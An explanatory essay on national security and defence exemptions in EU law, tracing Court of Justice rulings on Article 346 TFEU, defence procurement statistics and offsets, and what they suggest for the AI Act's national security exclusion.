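# National security exemptions in European technology law, and what they predict for the AI Act

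## What is a national security exemption in EU law?

A national security exemption is a rule that frees security or defence activity, wholly or partly, from a European Union law. The EU's member states have given it wide powers to legislate on their shared market and on personal data, which it has used to regulate public purchasing and, in 2024, artificial intelligence. But the member states have kept their armies and intelligence services under national control. These arrangements conflict whenever a soldier, spy or police officer buys or uses something that an EU law regulates, so the EU's treaties and many of its laws contain clauses to deal with the conflict. The wording of these clauses varies, and the differences matter a good deal.

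The army, the civilian intelligence service and the police of one member state could all buy the same software for following a person from camera to camera across a city. The police would have to follow the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. The army and the intelligence service would have no duties under the Act as long as they used the software exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

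The exemption in EU purchasing law is narrower than the AI Act's. A state may depart from EU tender rules when it buys arms, and the official list of arms includes "Cameras specifically designed for military use". But software that any shopping centre could buy does not become war material because the army buys it. The army may therefore have to hold a tender for a product that it can then use free of the AI Act. The intelligence service cannot use the arms rule because it has no military purpose, though it may be able to rely on secrecy. If national law makes telecoms companies send the service their customers' location records to match against the camera footage, EU privacy law applies to that duty, however strong the reason for it.

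### What the treaties provide

The basic rules are in two treaties. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out the Union's principles and institutions, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains the working rules on trade, competition and most other policies.

Article 4(2) TEU requires the European Union to respect its members' "essential State functions", including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. It adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article does not say this about law and order, so ordinary policing does not have the same protection.

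Several governments have relied on the words "sole responsibility" to argue that a national law made for national security falls entirely outside EU privacy legislation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020). The Court of Justice (from here on, the Court), which has the final word on what EU law means, held that the legislation does apply when the national law requires telecoms companies to store or hand over data. It has since repeated the principle that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, in the *Protectus* judgment quoted in MediaLaws' *5G infrastructure, national security and EU constitutionalism*. A government that relies on Article 4(2) still has to show that the EU law in question does not cover the activity or permits a departure from its rules.

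Meershoek (2022), in *Legal Basis for Regulating Military Strategic Procurement*, traces Article 346 TFEU to the 1950s, when a plan for a European Defence Community had failed and the founders of the European Economic Community wanted to preserve their military sovereignty. In the consolidated treaty (European Union, 2016), Article 346(1) contains two permissions. Under point (a), a state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security. Under point (b), a state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, "arms, munitions and war material", but the measures must not harm competition in the internal market for products that have no specifically military purpose.

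Point (b) covers only the products on a list that the Council, the body in which national ministers meet, drew up on 15 April 1958. The Council of the European Union's *Extract of Council Decision 255/58 of 15 April 1958* (2008) has fifteen entries, including warships, armoured trains, "Military electronic equipment" and military cameras. Koutrakos (2011), in *The role of law in Common Security and Defence Policy*, notes that the list appeared in the EU's Official Journal only 43 years after its adoption, in an answer to a parliamentary question. Software has no entry of its own, but the *Interpretative Communication on the application of Article 296 of the Treaty* (2006), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the list as generic enough to cover new technology. The communication, which uses the article's old number, also interprets point (b) as covering only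 equipment designed, developed and produced for specifically military purposes.

Point (a) has no list. The Commission accepts that it can cover dual-use equipment (equipment with both civilian and military uses), for non-military security as well as for defence. The intelligence service in the example would need to rely on point (a) and explain what a tender would force it to reveal.

Governments long took the words "it considers", which appear in both points, to mean that the judgment was theirs alone and that the whole defence sector lay outside EU law. Koutrakos writes that the EU institutions tolerated this, and that the European Parliament kept calling for the article's deletion as if no other remedy existed. The Commission concedes that the wording gives states broad discretion over how to protect their essential security interests. But the measure must also be necessary and the interest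 essential. The Commission's best argument is Article 348 TFEU, which provides a special procedure against improper use of Article 346. That procedure would be pointless if each state alone could decide whether its use was proper.

Under Article 348, the Commission and the state concerned first look for ways to adjust a measure that distorts competition. The Commission or another member state may also take an alleged abuse straight to the Court, which rules in private. The same procedure applies to measures taken under Article 347, which covers war, serious international tension and serious internal disturbances.

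Besides these special provisions, the TFEU contains ordinary public security exceptions to free movement. Article 36 TFEU lets a state restrict imports, exports and goods in transit for reasons of public security, just as it may to protect health or national treasures. The restriction must not be arbitrary discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade. Other articles make comparable exceptions for workers, services and businesses setting up in another member state. The Court has refused to derive a broader exception from these articles, and Koutrakos quotes a ruling against Italy in which it found no "inherent general exception" for public security in the treaty.

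### Scope exclusions, derogations and restriction clauses

An exemption can take three legal forms, and the choice of form settles who must prove what.

A scope exclusion means that the law does not apply to the activity at all. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, does not apply to products that firms develop or modify exclusively for national security or defence. The maker of a battlefield radio only has to be able to show that the radio fits this description, not that dropping the Act's requirements was necessary. An army that wants the Act's safeguards has to write them into the contract. The AI Act contains an exclusion of this type, and under the explanatory text in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a private contractor can benefit from it as much as a ministry can. Other relevant law still applies,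 such as the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg.

A derogation leaves the law in force but lets a state depart from it if the state can justify doing so. Article 346(1)(b) is the standard example. If an army wants to buy armoured vehicles from a national manufacturer without a tender, the vehicles are on the 1958 list, but the ministry still has to justify the exemption. Under the Commission's guidance, it must identify for each contract which essential security interest is at stake, how the purchase bears on that interest, and why it is necessary to set the procurement rules aside. Citing the country's geography, history or alliances is not enough, and neither are economic or industrial interests alone.

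The Court has been at least as demanding. In a 2018 judgment against Austria, the subject of *Thoughts on the converging exceptions to the EU procurement rules*, it required the state to show that a competitive tender could not have protected its interests. The preamble to an EU firearms regulation, in a Council of the European Union document, now restates the general rule that a state cannot depart from the treaty simply by invoking its security interests, and must show that the departure is necessary. The rest of EU law still applies when a state uses the derogation, including the proviso on competition in civilian goods. The EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, describes Article 346(1)(b) as a case-by-case derogation for exceptional situations, and blames the older, sweeping interpretation for fragmented markets and wasteful duplication.

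Under a restriction clause, the law still applies, but the state may limit particular rights in it through legislation that is necessary and proportionate. For example, the EU's directive on privacy and electronic communications requires confidentiality for messages and for the records of who contacted whom, when and where. Article 15(1) lets states restrict that confidentiality for national security, among other purposes. The Court ruled in 2020 that a state may order companies to store everyone's traffic and location data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must have an end date, though the state may extend it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and issue a binding decision. The state must also comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights whenever it restricts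 rights under such a clause.

When EU law applies to a decision, people can also keep some procedural rights even if the state pleads secrecy. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes how Hungary treats foreigners whom its security agencies regard as a threat. The agencies' opinion binds the immigration authority, but the file is secret, so neither the authority nor the foreigner learns the reasons. Judges may read the file. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that has litigated against this system for years, so is not a neutral observer, but the main point rests on the Court's own case law. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court ruled that a state may restrict the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary, and that the person must always learn the essence of the grounds. Letting a judge read the file is not enough, because the judge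 does not know what the foreigner could have said in reply.

### National security, defence, public security and law enforcement

In *La Quadrature du Net*, one of its 2020 judgments on data retention, the Court gave "national security" its own meaning in EU law, so that governments could not apply the term to anything they liked. National security is the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

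Public security is a wider category that includes serious crime and grave disorder, and EU law normally applies to it. In the same judgment, the Court distinguished the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat. It said that even serious disturbances are part of the general risk that every society faces, and that they do not justify measures as intrusive as a threat to national security can. This is why the 2020 rulings allow the storage of everybody's traffic and location data to counter a threat to national security, but only targeted storage to fight serious crime.

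Law enforcement means preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes. It is mostly police work and falls within public security. The EU legislates on it directly, for example on how police forces handle personal data. Defence concerns the armed forces and the protection of the state against external attack. The treaties do not define defence, but they contain a chapter on a common defence policy. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites that chapter and Article 4(2) TEU as grounds for excluding military systems.

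The line between national and public security is harder to draw than the line between military and non-military procurement. In 2006 the Commission thought that buyers could normally tell the two kinds of procurement apart, because soldiers and police still had different roles even where the threats overlapped. By contrast, a bomb plot is a crime, a danger to public security and, by the Court's definition, a threat to national security. A detective and an intelligence officer may be looking for the same plotter with the same software. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes the distinction between national and public security as difficult to interpret and apply, and predicts that the AI Act will add to the uncertainty.

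### How disputes reach the Court, and what the Court asks

Apart from the special action under Article 348, cases on these questions reach the Court by two routes. In one, the Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state, first by letter and then in a formal opinion, and it sues if the government does not give way. The European Commission's *Commission refers Austria to Court of Justice over the direct award* announced one such lawsuit, over Austria's requirement to award the printing of passports and identity cards to a single private company without a tender. A government cannot easily refuse to supply evidence on the ground that it is sensitive, because states must cooperate with the Commission's enquiries and the Commission owes them confidentiality.

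Individuals and campaign groups usually start in a national court instead. The national court can refer questions about the meaning or validity of EU law to the Court, a step called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The Court answers the questions, and the national court then decides the dispute. The answer binds that court and other national courts facing a similar issue. The 2020 rulings answered questions from a British tribunal, France's Council of State and Belgium's Constitutional Court.

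In many cases an Advocate General, a member of the Court who does not judge the case, first publishes an independent opinion on how the Court should decide. The judges do not have to follow it, but they often do. *AG Kokott Advocates Restrictive Interpretation of Security-Based Derogations of EU Procurement Law* describes Advocate General Kokott's opinion in the Austrian printing case, in which she argued for a strict interpretation of both Article 346 and the security derogations in ordinary legislation. The Court took the same approach.

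Once a state has shown a real security interest, the next question is usually whether its measure is proportionate. The measure must suit its aim and go no further than the aim requires, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 42/26* (2026) reports a March 2026 opinion in a case about an Estonian telecoms company that wanted to use Huawei equipment. Advocate General Ćapeta concluded that a state may exclude equipment from its networks because the manufacturer poses a risk to national security, but that the exclusion must be proportionate.

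Data retention shows how the test works. Storing phone records can help to trace a terrorist network, so it suits the aim. Storing everyone's records permanently goes further than necessary if a state could limit storage to certain places or groups, or to a period of acute danger. It is also a serious intrusion, because most of the people affected have done nothing to connect them with any threat. So a state may order the storage of everyone's records for a fixed period during a serious threat to national security, but not as a standing precaution.

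## When may a government skip EU procurement rules on defence grounds?

A government may buy military equipment outside the EU's procurement rules only if it can prove that an essential security interest requires it. The treaties have included essentially this condition since the 1950s, and it has been in Article 346(1)(b) since 2009. Meershoek recounts that governments believed until 1999 that the provision exempted all military procurement. The Court then rejected that view in cases about taxes, customs duties, helicopters and passports.

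### Taxes and customs duties

The Court first ruled on the article in 1999, in *Commission v Spain* (C-414/97). An EU directive exempted aircraft and warships from value added tax. Spain also exempted arms, ammunition and other exclusively military equipment that it bought from other member states. It argued that this wider exemption kept its armed forces effective for national defence and within NATO.

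The Court held that Spain had not shown the tax exemption to be necessary for its security. Koutrakos recounts that the judges relied on the preamble to the Spanish law, which gave financing military modernisation as the main purpose. Taxing the purchases would not have hurt that purpose, because Spain's own treasury would have kept all but the small percentage of the revenue that went to the European budget.

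Meershoek thinks the ruling added little to the law. In a 1986 case about the police in Northern Ireland, the Court had already said that the treaty's security exceptions cover only "exceptional and clearly defined cases". But the ruling let the Commission threaten that, if governments refused to legislate for a common defence market, it would sue them one by one and let the Court open the market instead.

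The EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, gave the broadest account of governments' discretion in 2003. In *Fiocchi Munizioni* (T-26/01), an Italian ammunition maker had complained to the Commission about Spanish subsidies to a rival, and Spain replied that the rival's work served national defence and fell under the article. The court accepted that states have particularly wide discretion in deciding which security needs to protect. If a state subsidises the production of arms on the 1958 list for that reason, EU competition rules do not apply, and the state need not notify the Commission of the subsidy. The court limited this to products on the list, however, and Koutrakos sees the judgment as following the Spanish case, since a state still had to meet the article's conditions.

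The governments then tried to stretch this discretion into near-immunity. Their fullest attempt was in the European Court of Justice case *European Commission v Republic of Finland* (2009) (C-284/05). Finland had charged no customs duties on military equipment it imported between 1998 and 2002, and Denmark, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden intervened on its side.

Finland argued that it could choose its own security measures. It would have to name the interests at stake and show that it firmly believed its measures were necessary, and only then could the Court look for misuse. It also said that, before joining the EU, it had signed confidentiality agreements with the countries that sold it advanced weapons, and it feared that customs paperwork would reveal the details to third parties. Finally, it argued that an EU regulation had suspended duties on certain weapons from January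 2003, and that its security interests had been the same a month earlier.

The Court rejected Finland's arguments because Finland had not proved that it needed the derogation. Higher costs do not justify a derogation, because customs duties help to fund the EU budget and a state that does not collect them leaves the others to pay its share. The customs officials who handle sensitive data have a duty of confidentiality, and the declarations that states send to the Commission contain too little detail to do harm. The 2003 regulation also counted against Finland, because suspending the duties implied that they were owed.

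The Court agreed with Finland on one point, that a state may black out parts of a document or withhold it completely if it does so case by case and as an exception. On the same day, the Court also ruled against Denmark, Germany, Greece, Italy and Sweden for the same practice.

### What makes a product military

The tax and customs cases mostly concerned equipment that everyone agreed was military, but the status of Italy's helicopters was disputed. For years the Italian state had bought helicopters for its fire brigades, coastguard, forestry corps and several police forces directly from the manufacturer Agusta, without a competitive tender, and those services flew only Agusta helicopters. In *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2008) (C-337/05), Italy argued before the European Court of Justice that the helicopters were dual-use items and therefore covered by the military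 exemption.

The Court held that the derogation covers only products intended for specifically military purposes, because the article's proviso on competition protects products "not intended for specifically military purposes". Italy admitted that the helicopters were certainly for civilian use and only possibly for military use. The Court added that helicopters for a military corps also need a tender if the corps will use them for civilian work. This mattered because some of them went to the Carabinieri, a military force with police duties.

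Two of Italy's other arguments failed for lack of evidence. It claimed that only Agusta could meet the technical requirements, and that a uniform fleet saved money on logistics and pilot training. The Court replied that Italy had described the advantages of a uniform fleet but had not shown that a new supplier would cause incompatibility or disproportionate difficulties. Italy also said that most other helicopter-producing states did the same. That may well have been true, but the Court did not treat it as a defence.

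An Italian ministerial decree also authorised such purchases without a tender. The Court ruled against it later in 2008 (C-157/06) for the same reason, and the Nordic Procurement Enforcement Legal Research Project's *Essential interests of security* reproduces the relevant paragraphs.

The Agusta cases left open whether a government can skip the EU tender procedure for a product that its army buys for a clearly military purpose but that civilians could use in much the same way. The European Court of Justice addressed this in *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (C-615/10, 2012). The Finnish military had bought a tiltable turntable, which turns and tilts objects during electromagnetic measurements, without following the procedure. The engineering firm InsTiimi challenged the purchase, and Finland's Supreme Administrative Court asked the European Court whether the military purpose was enough to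 exempt it.

The Court held that a declared military purpose was not enough. The purpose must also follow from the product's own characteristics, so the product must have been "specially designed, developed or modified significantly" for it. Meershoek calls the first requirement the subjective test and the second the objective test. An army can declare a military purpose for anything it buys, including office chairs, so the subjective test alone would exclude very little. The objective test depends on the product's engineering, which a court can check against drawings, specifications and the manufacturer's other sales.

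### Whether a tender would have protected the interest

Even if a product is military, the state has to explain why it could not follow the ordinary rules. The Court said so in the turntable case, and in 2014 it confirmed in *Schiebel Aircraft* (C-474/12) that the proportionality test applies. Austria required people who traded in military goods, and the legal representatives of companies that did, to be Austrian nationals, because it wanted to be sure that arms traders were trustworthy. The Court did not decide whether this was an essential security interest, but said that even if it was, a nationality condition had to be appropriate and necessary to achieve it.

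The Court applied the test most fully in *Commission v Austria* (C-187/16), the 2018 passport case. Passports are not war material, so the 1958 list did not cover them. Austria relied instead on exceptions in the EU's procurement directives for contracts that need special security measures or affect essential interests. Advocate General Kokott (2017) treated those exceptions and Article 346 as expressions of one principle and interpreted them together.

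A 1996 Austrian law required federal offices to order their security printing from Österreichische Staatsdruckerei, the former state printing office. By the time of the case the printer was in private hands, and its holding company had a stock market listing. Austria gave three reasons for keeping the arrangement:

- **One printer is easier to supervise than several.** Kokott agreed, but this explained only why Austria used a single printer at a time. It did not explain why the printer always had to be the same one.
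- **Officials had special inspection powers over Staatsdruckerei.** Kokott answered that Austria could pass a law giving officials the same powers over any firm that printed secure documents in the country. It could also require the firm to work from a permanent Austrian site and to process the data only in Austria.
- **The state trusted Staatsdruckerei.** Austria feared that a foreign printer might have to cooperate with its home country's intelligence services. Kokott accepted that a state may guard against this. But Austria had kept no special share in Staatsdruckerei and had put no limits on the sale of its shares, so foreign investors could have bought the trusted printer itself.

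The Court followed her strict approach. According to Sanchez-Graells, in *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control*, the judges are reluctant to exempt a contract if the state could easily impose the same controls on another supplier. He also notes that the current procurement directive, from 2014, has the same test. A state can use the security exception only if "less intrusive measures", such as confidentiality requirements, cannot guarantee the protection of its security interests.

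Poland had a similar arrangement to Austria's, but with a printer that the state owned outright. Its procurement law exempted the production of secure documents, including identity documents, excise stamps and ballot papers, and Poland argued that state control of the printer protected security and supply. In 2023 the Court ruled against it (C-601/21) because Poland had not shown that a tender with strict security conditions would have failed to protect the same interests.

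State ownership can justify a direct award without any security argument, but only under a separate rule for in-house suppliers. The authority must control the supplier as it controls its own departments, and the supplier must do most of its work for that authority. Italy tried this argument for Agusta and lost, because private shareholders had owned part of the company since 1974.

### The test, applied to a turntable and a drone

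Put together, the rulings give a government four questions to answer before it relies on Article 346(1)(b) for a purchase:

1. Is the product on the 1958 list?
2. Does the buyer intend it for specifically military purposes, and did someone design, develop or substantially modify it for those purposes?
3. Which essential security interest is at stake in this contract?
4. Why would a less restrictive procedure not protect that interest? For example, why would a tender with confidentiality clauses, security vetting and inspections not be enough?

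The government bears the burden of proof on all four. If it fails, it may still avoid a fully open tender, because Directive 2009/81/EC offers more flexible procedures for defence contracts.

The Finnish turntable could plausibly pass the first question. The last entry on the 1958 list covers equipment designed exclusively for studying, making, testing or checking listed arms, which might include a platform for testing weapons. The buyer's military purpose was not in much doubt either. The harder question was the design, which the Court left to the Finnish judges. If the supplier sold the same model to car makers for antenna tests and had only fitted a stronger plate for the army, that would not be a substantial modification, and the army would need to follow the tender rules. If engineers had developed the platform to hold an armoured vehicle at the angles from which an enemy radar would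 see it, the army could go on to the remaining questions.

The army might then argue that the measurements reveal how visible its vehicles are to an enemy. Keeping that secret is surely an essential security interest. But the firm that builds the turntable does not need to see the measurements, and the army can bind it to secrecy about anything sensitive it has to know about the vehicles. The Court said in Agusta that a need for confidentiality "in no way prevents" a competitive tender. The army would need a better reason, for instance that publishing the technical requirements would be enough for an adversary to work out what it was testing.

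An army might want 500 drones of a model that surveyors use, with a contractor adding software for encrypted communication and for recognising military vehicles. The list includes aircraft for military use, and the army's purpose is military, but the drone must also be a military product by its own characteristics. *Defence Procurement*, a 2012 commentary on the turntable ruling, describes the specifically military purpose as hard to determine for products with dual or mixed uses. Software makes it harder still. If the contractor could delete its programs and leave a working survey drone, it is difficult to see the drone as substantially modified. The army has a much better case if the contractor has rebuilt the radio, navigation and flight controls around the software, so that the aircraft is no longer much use for surveying.

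The army would probably have to buy the drones under the normal rules, though this is uncertain because none of these rulings involved software of this kind. The vehicle-recognition software is a better candidate for the derogation because its developers wrote it for military use. The army could buy it under a separate contract, but would have to explain why a tender would endanger security. It could not easily exempt the drones by buying them under the same contract, because any civilian product could then be exempted by installing military software on it.

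The army might also worry about who made the drones. Kokott accepted in the passport case that a state may avoid depending on non-EU suppliers for sensitive goods. That concern can justify conditions on who may bid, but it does not make a survey drone war material.

### Military subsidies that reach a civilian market

The ban on harming competition in civilian products also applies to subsidies, where the Commission has enforced it without going to court. In 1998 Italy funded research and development for a military helicopter, the A139. Five years later the manufacturer, by then called AgustaWestland, began to sell a fully civilian version, the AW139. Italy was also funding a military version of the BA609, a tilt-rotor, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. A joint venture was developing a civilian version.

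According to a Commission announcement reproduced on the trade website HeliHub (*AgustaWestland to pay back Eu25 million in EU subsidies*, 2011), the Commission concluded in October 2009 that the funding for AgustaWestland had supported military projects. But it found that the funding had also helped the civilian versions of the aircraft and distorted competition, because of how much the military and civilian aircraft had in common and how they had followed each other. The Commission and Italy then worked out a correction under Article 348.

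The agreed repayment terms differed for each aircraft. For the A139, AgustaWestland would repay Italy up to €25 million, as a fixed amount for each helicopter delivered. Because the civilian tilt-rotor was not yet on the market, the company would pay a rising amount per aircraft for up to 20 years, capped at the total aid. The Commission wanted to remove the extra profit that military funding had brought to civilian sales. Joaquín Almunia, the commissioner for competition, called it the first decision under this procedure on military support spilling over into a civilian market, and said the Commission would treat similar cases in the same way.

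The case is a useful precedent for technology that starts in a defence programme and is later sold commercially. The Commission did not object to the military funding or require Italy to separate the military and civilian work in advance. It let the civilian sales happen and later secured repayment. But the agreement came 13 years after the funding began and eight years after the civilian helicopter went on sale. It also depended on the Commission finding out about the funding and on Italy's willingness to negotiate. The money went back to the Italian government, so any competitor that had lost sales to the AW139 in the meantime got nothing.

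### Are judges competent to decide what security requires?

The governments' main objection to this case law is that judges are badly placed to second-guess security needs. A court does not see the intelligence reports a ministry relies on, and judges do not have to fight with the equipment bought through a tender. Finland made a legal version of this objection when it argued that a firm belief should be enough.

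Meershoek makes the case more carefully. He argues that, besides wanting the best product for the lowest price, states buy arms to be stronger than possible adversaries, depend less on foreign suppliers, keep their own arms industries alive and strengthen alliances. His example is Australia, which cancelled a €60 billion order for French submarines in 2021 in favour of an alliance with the United States and Britain. Tender rules, by contrast, are based on the idea that a buyer should not care where its supplier comes from.

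Meershoek therefore concludes that a ruling on a tax exemption is very weak evidence of how far a state that gives adequate reasons may exempt the purchase of actual weapons. He expects EU judges to examine such purchases less closely, because their only purpose is military security. His reading of the cases seems right. Spain lost over VAT, Finland over customs duties, Italy over civilian helicopters, and Austria and Poland over printing, so none of these governments had to defend its choice of a tank or a warship.

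The Court has accepted part of the objection. States have wide discretion in defining their essential security interests, and the judges have rarely disputed their definitions. In the passport case, Kokott readily agreed that counterfeit-proof documents and a reliable supply of them can affect national security. She doubted only whether protecting personal data could too.

Governments have also won under the treaty's ordinary public security exceptions. In *Campus Oil* (1984), the Court let Ireland make oil importers buy part of their supply from a state-owned refinery, so that the country would not depend too heavily on fuel from Britain. The scheme could also bring economic benefits, as long as these were secondary. Greece lost a seemingly similar case in 2001 after relying on an economic argument about its refineries. Much therefore depends on what a government can prove and how it argues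 its case.

But the Court has not accepted that the state alone decides what is necessary. Its method also weakens the complaint that judges lack the competence to review these decisions, because most of its questions need no military expertise. In the Spanish case, the judges read the preamble to Spain's own law. In the Finnish case, they looked at what customs officials would see. In the Austrian case, Kokott checked whether the government had taken the precautions its own argument implied, such as guarding against a sale of the trusted passport printer.

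The objection would be much stronger if a government awarded an ammunition contract to a domestic factory because it feared that foreign suppliers would keep their shells for themselves in a war. A judge cannot easily test that prediction. The Court would presumably still ask why the government could not hold a tender and require bidders to keep production capacity or stocks on its territory. It is unclear how much evidence the Court would demand in reply, since none of the governments in these cases made that argument.

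## How much defence buying follows EU procurement rules?

Between 2011 and 2015, governments did less than a tenth of their defence procurement, by value, under EU rules. That was well above the earlier share, so they changed their behaviour somewhat after the Court's first rulings and a new EU law. But they still bought most of their equipment, and nearly all of their largest weapons systems, by other routes. Some of those routes are lawful, and the statistics do not separate them from the rest.

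### The 2006 communication and the 2009 directive

In its 2006 communication on the derogation, the European Commission estimated that the then 25 member states spent more than €80 billion a year on defence procurement and exempted most of the contracts from EU rules. It said governments did this because they were unsure how far the derogation extended and because they found the ordinary procurement directive ill-suited to defence, which led many to avoid it even when they had no legal ground for an exemption.

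The communication dealt only with the first problem. It explained how the Commission interpreted the existing conditions and what a ministry had to justify for each contract, but it did not change the law. The second problem needed legislation, and the EU adopted Directive 2009/81/EC three years later.

The directive applies to military equipment and to "sensitive" security purchases, meaning those that involve classified information, if the contract is worth more than a set threshold. A border force that buys an encrypted radio network may therefore have to follow it too. It gives these buyers more freedom than ordinary public buyers have:

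- **Negotiation.** The buyer publishes a notice, picks a limited number of suitable firms and negotiates with them. It needs no special reason to do so.
- **Secrecy.** The buyer can make bidders and their subcontractors commit to protecting classified information, and can reject firms that it has grounds to consider unreliable.
- **Supply.** The buyer can ask for evidence that export controls will not block deliveries, and for a commitment to meet extra demand in a crisis.
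- **Urgency.** If a crisis leaves no time for the normal deadlines, the buyer can negotiate without publishing a notice first.

These tools make Article 346 harder to invoke, because a ministry that cites secrecy now has to explain why the directive's secrecy clauses were not enough.

The directive also has exclusions of its own, which governments can use without invoking Article 346. It does not apply to contracts for intelligence activities, purchases from another government, purchases under the rules of an international organisation, or programmes in which at least two member states develop a new product through joint research. Each exclusion has a sensible use. For example, an army that wants an ally's surplus tanks can hardly invite rival bids for them. But a government could also order new weapons from a foreign manufacturer through that country's defence ministry, without giving competitors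 a chance to bid. The directive forbids using exclusions to get round its rules, but some firms complained about government-to-government sales and asked the Commission for guidance and enforcement.

### What the figures count

The main source is the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016), which evaluated the directive's first years. It compares the value of published contracts with governments' total spending on defence procurement, €81–82 billion a year.

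| What the figure counts | Years | Value per year | Share of defence procurement spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts published EU-wide before the directive, under the civil rules or on the European Defence Agency's bulletin board | 2008–10 | €2.9 billion | 3.3% |
| Contracts under the directive | 2011–15 | €6.2 billion | 7.6% |
| Contracts under the directive, plus defence and security contracts under the civil rules | 2011–15 | €7.8 billion | 9.5% |

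The Commission concluded that the directive had more than doubled the value of contracts awarded in open competition. This slightly overstates the increase, because buyers awarded 23% of the value under the directive without publishing a notice beforehand. The share they opened to competition was therefore nearer 6% of spending.

However, 7.6% is not a compliance rate, because the total includes everything governments spent on defence investment and supplies, whether or not the directive applied to it. That includes small contracts and joint development programmes that began long before 2009. The other 90% or so consists of purchases that the directive never covered, purchases that governments validly exempted and purchases that they should have put out to tender. The Commission did not say how large each part was.

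Britain, which has since left the EU, accounted for over half the value of contracts under the directive, nearly €17 billion out of €30.85 billion. On the report's figures, the share for all the other countries together works out at only about 4.5%.

The share of defence procurement spending that went to contracts awarded under the directive varied widely between states. It was 38.4% in Lithuania, 36.4% in Slovakia and 10.3% in France, but only 1.3% in the Netherlands and about 1% in Sweden and Austria. Six states, including Spain and Greece, published no contract awards under the directive in five years, although they published some defence contracts under the civil rules.

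Foreign companies directly won about 10% of the value of contracts under the directive, and local subsidiaries of foreign groups won roughly another 40%. The second figure is an underestimate because the Commission counted only subsidiaries of the world's 100 largest arms companies. Direct cross-border buying stayed at roughly the same share of total spending as before the directive. A foreign manufacturer's best way into a national market seems to have been to own a factory there.

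The Commission offered several explanations for the low use of the directive. Only three states had written it into national law by the August 2011 deadline, and the last did so in 2013. Some officials may not have known the rules well, and the financial crisis had delayed big projects. The Commission also thought governments were probably still interpreting the exemptions too broadly.

The European Commission's *Simplifying defence and sensitive security procurement* (2026), a call for evidence on further reform, still describes defence procurement as fragmented, slow and not very transparent.

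### Offsets

An offset is work or investment that a government demands for its own industry in return for a contract. If a state buys armoured vehicles abroad, it might ask the manufacturer to have the turrets built locally, which is a direct offset. It might instead ask for an indirect offset, which can be military, such as orders for an unrelated weapon, or civil, such as investment in a car parts factory.

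The European Commission argued in 2006 that civil offsets serve general economic interests, so the derogation does not cover them even when it covers the weapons contract. These offsets can also harm competition in civilian products, which the treaty forbids.

Before the directive, 18 member states had rules that systematically demanded offsets. By 2016 all of them had abolished or revised these rules, and those that remained allowed offsets only case by case, under the conditions of Article 346. This is the clearest change the Commission achieved on paper, but practice changed less. The Commission concluded from industry feedback and US Department of Commerce figures that governments still demanded offsets, perhaps slightly less often, and that they were moving away from civil offsets.

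The directive offered a lawful substitute for offsets by letting buyers require the winning firm to put part of the work out to competitive subcontracting. Buyers hardly ever used this option. According to the European Commission, one of the main reasons was that it did not guarantee work for local companies. This makes it hard to believe that governments had wanted offsets only for security.

The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against such practices only if it learns of them, and a government that relies on Article 346 does not have to publish the contract. The Court's rulings on Article 346 did not settle how far a government may demand offsets when it buys a major weapon.

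### Belgium's contract with FN Herstal

A Belgian case shows how a national court may treat a purchase of actual weapons. In 2024 the Belgian defence ministry awarded FN Herstal, a Belgian arms manufacturer, a 20-year partnership for light weapons that included maintenance, research, weapon rental and ammunition supply. The ministry relied on Article 346(1)(b) and negotiated without publishing a notice.

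The German manufacturer Heckler & Koch argued before the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, that some of the activities were not strictly military, that the real motive was industrial, and that the ministry could have split the contract into lots and opened some of them to competition. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, on 27 June 2024 the court refused to suspend the award, and it later rejected the request to annul it.

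After reviewing confidential and public evidence, the judges found that the equipment was on the 1958 list and had a specifically military purpose. They accepted that Belgium needed a secure supply and should not have to depend on foreign suppliers, and that the parts of the partnership belonged together. They also found that 20 years was justified, based on accounting evidence about how long the investments would take to pay off.

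They also found that Heckler & Koch lacked standing (a sufficient legal interest in the case) because it did not make ammunition and so could not have won the whole package. This reasoning is a little circular, because Heckler & Koch was objecting to the use of a single package. If the ministry had split the contract, the company could presumably have bid for at least the weapons.

The EU's Court of Justice might have been stricter, because the directive already has provisions on security of supply. Belgium could reply that the Commission conceded in 2016 that these provisions cannot fully guarantee a state's security of supply. The Belgian ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but it fits Meershoek's expectation that judges will be more lenient about weapons than about taxes or passports.

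### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Commission proposed the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package of laws to speed up rearmament. The Council gave its final approval on 9 October 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light to laws boosting EU defence industry* (2026).

The most important change for procurement is to the thresholds. The directive used to apply to supply and service contracts from €443,000, according to the law firm CMS, and to building works from €5.38 million. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus V* (2026) gives the new thresholds as €2 million and €10 million. More contracts therefore fall outside the directive without a government having to give a security reason. The effect on total spending may be modest, because large weapons programmes account for so much of it, but the change could matter more for software. An army buying a €1.5 million image-recognition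 program would previously have had to follow the directive or justify an exemption, and now it doesn't have to do either.

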